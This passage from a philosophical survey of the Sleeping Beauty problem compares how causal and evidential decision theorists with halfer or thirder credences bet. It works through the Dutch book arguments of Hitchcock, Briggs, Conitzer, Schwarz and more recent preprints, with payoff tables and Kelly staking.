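| | Credence in heads 1/3 | Credence in heads 1/2 |
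|---|---|---|
| Causal | g > 2l | g > l |
| Evidential | g > 4l | g > 2l |

If the bet wins $15 or loses $10, only the causal halfer accepts. If it wins $30 or loses $10, everyone accepts except the evidential thirder. A bookmaker who finds that Beauty insists on odds better than 2 to 1 cannot infer her credence without knowing which version of expected utility she uses, because she could be a causal thirder or an evidential halfer.

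Accepting the bet is no evidence about the coin and has no effect on it, so the two are evidentially and causally independent. The versions of expected utility disagree because Beauty's accepting on one day is correlated with her accepting on the other. When 10,000 people each had their own coin, correlation multiplied the value of a good bet without making it bad. Here it can make a good bet bad, because Beauty bets twice if she is losing and only once if she is winning.

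On Sunday, everyone can agree that the plan to accept the bet at every awakening is worth ½ · g − ½ · 2l, which is positive when g > 2l. A functional theorist evaluates whole rules without conditioning on what she observes, so she can use this value on Monday and Tuesday too. She therefore knows how to bet without deciding whether her credence in heads should be one half or one third.

### Hitchcock's Dutch book

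Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that Beauty should be a thirder, because a halfer will accept a losing set of bets. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, sets out the payoffs:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's bet | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer thinks each bet is fair and would want it if it paid a few cents more. A thirder refuses the bets she is offered on waking, since she values each at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, or about −$3.33.

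It matters that the bookie offers the same bet at every awakening. Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders in which Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and another on Monday that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. She seems to lose $5 either way. Briggs (2010), in *Putting a Value on Beauty*, explains why this fails. If Beauty knows that the bookie makes the second offer only on Monday, she learns from the offer what day it is, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses. If he also makes it on Tuesday, she gains $5 overall on tails. Hitchcock avoids the problem by having the bookie sleep and wake on Beauty's schedule and take the same drug, so that he never knows more than she does.

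Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out in 2002 that such bets guarantee a loss for only some halfers. An evidential halfer values the waking bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −$5 and declines it, although she thinks heads is as likely as tails. Bradley and Leitgeb also reply to Hitchcock in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*. They think an agent's fair betting odds should match her credence only under certain conditions, one of which earlier authors had overlooked.

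A causal halfer accepts Hitchcock's bets, but Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, denies that this makes her irrational. He imagines two people who each receive a box, where a coin toss has determined whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. Opening an empty box costs each of them $40. Whatever the other person does, each improves her expected result by ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = $10 if she opens her own box. But if both open, each loses $80 when the boxes are empty, and so loses $10 on average. Schwarz then makes the two people clones, who will surely choose alike. An evidentialist leaves her box closed and a causal theorist opens it, as in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin.

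Beauty's payoffs have the same structure if the bet she is offered at each waking wins $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails. Adding a Sunday bet that costs $65 and pays $140 on tails turns her average loss into a certain loss of $5. Schwarz concludes that she should accept the loss, because she can't control both of her choices at any one time.

This is a consistent position for someone who already has good reasons to be both a halfer and a causal theorist. But a causal theorist who is undecided about her credence in heads can avoid the loss by becoming a thirder, without changing her decision theory. Hitchcock's argument may therefore still give her a reason to prefer one third.

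### Briggs's pairings

Briggs states the two answers as general rules. Let P(W) be Beauty's credence in a possible world W, leaving aside the question of when in that world she is. Let N_W be the number of awakenings there that fit her evidence. Under the Halfer Rule, her credence in W is simply P(W). Under the Thirder Rule, it is

P(W) · N_W / Σ P(W*) · N_W*

where the sum runs over all the worlds W* that fit her evidence. For heads this gives (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 2) = 1/3.

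Now let X_W be what a single waking bet pays in world W. A causal thirder multiplies X_W by a credence proportional to P(W) · N_W. An evidential halfer multiplies her credence P(W) by the total N_W · X_W, since she expects to make the same bet at every awakening. Both therefore accept exactly when

Σ P(W) · N_W · X_W > 0

A causal thirder accounts for the number of awakenings once, in the credence, and an evidential halfer accounts for it once, in the payoff. A causal halfer leaves it out, and an evidential thirder counts it twice, in both the credence and the payoff.

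Briggs proves that anyone who bets by this inequality is immune to Dutch books. In the original problem, this is because Beauty accepts a waking bet that pays x on heads and y on tails only if x + 2y is positive. Over the whole experiment she gets x on heads or 2y on tails, so by her Sunday credences the waking bets have a positive expected total. The bets she accepts on Sunday also have a positive expected total, so all her bets together cannot lose money on both heads and tails.

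Evidential thirders can also be led into a guaranteed loss. On Sunday they will accept a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening they will accept a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails, if offered a few extra cents. They count the tails winnings as $10 because tails brings two awakenings, so the bet breaks even: 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0. Together, the bets lose $5 whichever way the coin lands. Briggs therefore concludes that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists halfers, and reaches the same conclusion by scoring credences for accuracy instead of betting on them.

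The evidential half of this result requires Beauty to be certain that she will choose the same way at both awakenings. Suppose instead that accepting now raises her credence that she accepts on the other day, if there is one, by only 0.8. An evidential halfer then accepts whenever g > 1.8l, so she would take a bet that wins $19 or loses $10, and would lose an average of 50 cents per experiment.

Briggs still thinks thirding is the better view, because the Halfer Rule is sensitive to irrelevant information. In Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", a friend rolls a die to decide whether to show Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If the coin lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday and sees only Monday's paper. If Beauty sees red, she can rule out only the world where the coin landed heads and blue came first. The coin landed heads in only one of the three equally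 likely worlds that remain, so the Halfer Rule lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. If she sees blue, it falls to 1/3 as well.

### White, black and grey rooms

Conitzer uses this kind of information to construct a Dutch book against evidential theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. Beauty now wakes on both days, and two fair coins determine the colour of her room. The first coin has a white side and a black side, and Monday's room is the colour it lands on. The second has a grey side and a side marked "opposite". If it lands grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands "opposite", Tuesday's room is black if Monday's was white, and white if Monday's was black.

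The bookie sells her two kinds of ticket. The first, on Sunday, costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands grey. The other costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin lands "opposite", and he offers it whenever she wakes in a white or a black room. If she buys every ticket, her results are:

| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
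| Tuesday's room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Sunday's ticket | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday's ticket | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday's ticket | none | +$9 | +$9 | none |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's ticket is worth buying on either theory, since its average payout is $21.

Suppose that Beauty then wakes in a white room. She can rule out only the last column. Each of the other three worlds contains exactly two awakenings, one of them in a white room, so halfers and thirders should both give each world a credence of 1/3. Her credence in "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A causal theorist values the ticket at

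2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −$2

and declines. An evidential theorist reasons that if the coin landed "opposite", she also wakes in a black room, where she faces the same choice with the colours reversed. If she buys here, she will almost certainly buy there. She values buying at

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +$4

and buys. In a black room she would reason in the same way, so she buys every ticket and loses $2 for certain.

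By Beauty's Sunday credences, always buying the second kind of ticket has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −$3. Conitzer explains that it looks better to her in the white room because she counts what she would win by buying in a black room, but has ruled out the one world where buying there loses money.

Briggs's immunity proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Conitzer's argument needs the further assumption that a choice is evidence about choices the agent makes with different but symmetric information. If Beauty treated her choice in a white room as evidence only about her choices in white rooms, she would value the ticket at −$2, as the causal theorist does.

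Conitzer thinks that would be unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the sides. A defender of evidential theory could add a difference to the story, such as a brain scan showing that separate parts of Beauty's brain make decisions in white and black rooms. But the scan could equally show that the colour makes no difference to her decisions, and the Dutch book needs to work in only one version of the story. The correlation need not be perfect. If buying in one room raises her credence that she buys in the other by d, the ticket is worth 6(1 + d) − 8 dollars, so she buys whenever d is above 1/3.

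The argument also works without memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people, White and Black, who think alike and share a bank account. There is a 1/4 chance that only White wakes, a 1/4 chance that only Black does, and a 1/2 chance that both do, in separate rooms. When White wakes, she conditions on that fact in the ordinary way, and her credence that Black is also awake becomes ½ / ¾ = 2/3. The betting calculations are the same as before, and together they lose $2. This result holds whatever one's view about Sleeping Beauty. Conitzer is less sure that a loss shared by two people shows that they are irrational, but notes that, unlike the players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, they want exactly the same thing.

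An evidentialist who cooperates with her twin cannot easily reject the assumption, because she already treats her choice as evidence about what similar agents do. She could adopt an updateless version of her theory and judge the rule "buy in white and black rooms" by her Sunday credences. She would then value the rule at −$3 and refuse to buy. Without that change, she would be better off not knowing whether her room is white or black. If the lights were too dim for her to tell, but she could see that the room was not grey, all four worlds would remain possible. Under the Halfer Rule she would then value buying at −$3 and refuse. On Sunday she would therefore pay to keep the lights dim, much as Wells's evidentialist pays not to look inside Newcomb's box.

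### Two coins against the Halfer Rule

Conitzer's second paper, *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015), argues against the credences that Briggs recommends to evidential theorists. In its example, researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which one she is looking at. Suppose she sees heads. This rules out only the case where both coins landed tails, so under the Halfer Rule her credence that the coins landed the same way is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she saw tails. Yet she knew on Sunday that the chance of a match was 1/2, and seeing how one fair coin landed is no evidence about whether the other matches it. Under the Thirder Rule her credence stays at 1/2, because she sees heads at two awakenings if both coins landed heads, but at only one if the coins differ.

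In a betting version of the example, Beauty accepts a fair bet on Sunday that wins $25 if the coins match and loses $25 if they don't. At each awakening, the bookie offers her a bet that wins $10 if the coins differ and loses $15 if they match. A causal theorist who uses the Halfer Rule values this bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 15, or about $1.67. An evidential theorist who makes Conitzer's assumption about symmetric choices values it at twice that, so both accept. Beauty then loses $5 overall, because she wins $25 and loses $30 if the coins match, and loses $25 and wins $20 if they differ.

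A halfer can avoid this problem by treating her present awakening as randomly selected from all the awakenings she has in the actual world. This restores a credence of 1/2 in the two-coin case. But Conitzer notes that in a case of John Pittard's, the same method gives different credences to two people with the same information, so anyone could profit by betting with both of them.

### Staking a share of one's wealth

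In the preprint *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Abramowitz (2025) objects that all these arguments assume Beauty maximises her expected winnings. Suppose she may stake any share of her wealth at even odds each time she wakes. Staking everything on tails would maximise her expected wealth, but if she repeated the experiment often enough, she would be certain to go bankrupt. Abramowitz has her maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth instead.

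Let b be the share she stakes on tails at each awakening. Over two experiments, one with heads and one with tails, her wealth is multiplied by

(1 − b)(1 + b)²

which is largest when b = 1/3. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for choosing stakes that maximise growth, tells a bettor at even odds to stake p − (1 − p) on an outcome with probability p. A stake of 1/3 corresponds to a probability of 2/3 for tails. Abramowitz concludes that Beauty should be a thirder.

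However, this inference assumes that Beauty is a causal theorist. Maximising the growth rate amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so we can work out what each of the four agents would stake. A causal thirder maximises 1/3 · log(1 − b) + 2/3 · log(1 + b). An evidential halfer, who expects to make the same bet twice on tails, maximises ½ · log(1 − b) + ½ · 2 log(1 + b). The second expression is one and a half times the first, so both are largest at the same stake. The best stakes on tails are:

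| | Credence in heads 1/3 | Credence in heads 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1/3 | 0 |
| Evidential | 3/5 | 1/3 |

A stake of one third therefore leaves the same two candidates as odds of 2 to 1. Abramowitz also proves that thirders who accept only bets that increase growth avoid Dutch books, and that halfers who follow this policy don't. But the halfers in the proof evaluate each waking bet as if they would make it only once. An evidential halfer would count the result on tails twice, and so accept exactly the same bets as the thirder. The preprint makes a good case against staking everything, but it doesn't settle what Beauty's credence should be.

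### A recent defence of one half

In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, also a preprint, Zhang (2026) accepts Briggs's pairing and argues that Beauty should be an evidential halfer because causal theory is unsuitable here. The first of Zhang's three reasons is that causal theory normally applies when the relevant facts already lie in the past, as in Newcomb's problem, whereas on Monday Beauty's Tuesday decision is still to come. But causal theory requires only that her present choice not influence her choice on the other day, and the drug ensures this whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

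Zhang also argues that Hitchcock's bets do not guarantee a loss, because a causal theorist who foresaw them could refuse to take part in the experiment. But anyone can avoid a Dutch book by refusing to play. Giving Beauty the extra option of leaving the experiment changes her decision problem. Meacham made the same point about agents who can bind themselves.

Zhang's remaining reason involves a case in which tails means 100 awakenings instead of two. Beauty would then be more likely to choose differently on different days, which should make causal theory more suitable, yet a causal halfer would lose even more money. The extra loss comes from combining causal theory with a credence of one half. A causal thirder would have a credence of 1/101 in heads, accept the bet only if g were above 100l, and avoid the loss. A thirder can therefore use the same example against halfing.

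Evidential halfers have difficulties of their own that Zhang does not resolve. Zhang agrees with Lewis that Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday, which leaves Beauty open to Draper and Pust's Dutch book. Evidential theory does not protect her, because she makes only one bet after hearing the day. Zhang also grants that a halfer who sees red paper in Technicolor Beauty should have a credence of 1/3 in heads, and says only that this doesn't affect her credence before she sees the colour. But if the halfer thinks she would choose the same way on seeing blue, she will accept the bets Briggs designed for evidential thirders and lose $5. Zhang cites Conitzer's Dutch book but does not answer it.

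### Beauty on Wednesday

Schwarz now defends halfing on different grounds. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025), he says that one half is the most plausible answer if there are genuine norms about how an agent's beliefs should develop over time, and that one third follows if there are none. Kenny Easwaran asked him how confident Beauty should be in heads on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. One half seems obvious, but Schwarz's view appeared to imply two thirds. If it is Monday and the coin landed tails, Beauty's plans for what to believe after her next sleep have no effect, because the researchers will reset her mind. If she ignores that possibility when she plans, her remaining credences are 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in tails, so heads has two thirds of the total.

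He tests the idea with two deals. An agent has a credence of 1/2 in H and 1/4 in each of T₁ and T₂. She can pay a price x for a deal that returns $1 if H is true, nothing if T₂ is true, and x if T₁ is true. Its expected value is ½(1 − x) − ¼x, so she should pay up to about 67 cents, which matches the credence of two thirds.

But Beauty can be confident that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same plan on both days. The second deal reflects this. If T₁ is true, the agent loses whatever her perfect twin paid for the same deal. If the twin paid y, the deal is worth

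½(1 − x) − ¼x − ¼y

An evidentialist assumes that her twin pays the same as she does (y = x), so she pays up to 50 cents. A causal theorist would pay up to 67 cents if she were sure that her twin had paid nothing, and up to 33 cents if sure that the twin had paid $1. But her twin reasons as she does, so only a limit of 50 cents fits what she expects the twin to pay. Schwarz takes this to suggest a Wednesday credence of one half on both theories, though he isn't sure how to prove it directly for causal theory. The causal argument also requires the agent to wait until her expectations and choice agree, as in deliberational theories.

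In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) rejects Schwarz's defence of halfing and uses dreams to argue against Lewis's position. While Beauty is dreaming, her credence in heads is 1/2. Principles that Lewis's followers accept imply that it falls below 1/2 when she wakes and takes into account that someone has woken her today. With two further assumptions about her credences while dreaming, Ackermans derives a credence of 1/3 on waking. If the argument works, it supports thirding without first settling how Beauty should evaluate a bet.
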